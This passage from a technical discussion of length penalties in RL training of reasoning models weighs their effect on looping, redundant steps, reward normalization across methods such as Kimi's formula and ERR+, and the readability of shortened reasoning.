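A penalty that applies only to correct answers does little to discourage loops directly, because a response that loops until the token limit normally scores 0, the same as a short wrong one. The penalty can still reduce loops indirectly, since a model that stops soon after finding the answer has less opportunity to start repeating itself.

Tan and colleagues report that their full method cut the number of responses over the length limit, most of them repetitive, from about 110 of 1,024 under GRPO to one or two. Besides penalizing length, the method scores overlong responses at −1 and gives less weight to text after the answer, so the length penalty may have played only a small part.

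A length penalty seems to remove text without selecting the least useful parts. The model trained with only the penalty still had about 0.97 redundant steps per 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.66 for the model trained only with less weight after the answer. A penalty on repeated n-grams is also more specific than a length penalty, because it targets the repeated tokens.

Loops can also weaken a length penalty. Suppose three correct answers have 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens and a loop has 32,000. Kimi's formula gives the correct answers +0.50, +0.48 and +0.47, so there is almost no pressure to shorten them. *ERR+* (2026) likewise penalizes long wrong answers but gives no bonus to short ones. It tries to solve the problem by squeezing extreme values into a fixed range, but it still includes the loop in the average and standard deviation, so the three correct answers remain close together. Arora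 and Zanette avoid the problem by comparing correct answers only with each other.

It is less clear whether length penalties make reasoning harder to read. A model can save tokens by skipping a needless check, which helps the reader, or by dropping words and steps from its argument, which doesn't. A length penalty rewards both equally. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with a length penalty and wrote in shorthand, but the shorthand often saved no tokens, so the penalty may not have caused it.

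Short reasoning can be easy to follow. Ring-Zero's solutions were much shorter than those of its four rivals, and the judge model rated them clearer. But Ring-Zero's training removed parts of whole solutions rather than penalizing each token, so this result is only weak evidence about length penalties. Arora and Zanette measured accuracy and length, and Tan and colleagues also counted redundant steps, but neither team tested whether readers could follow the shortened reasoning.

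Even removing checks could make a model miss mistakes. Tan and colleagues' method uses the known answer to decide which text is redundant, but the model doesn't have that answer when it solves a new problem. A check that looks useless after a correct result could have caught a mistake after a wrong one.
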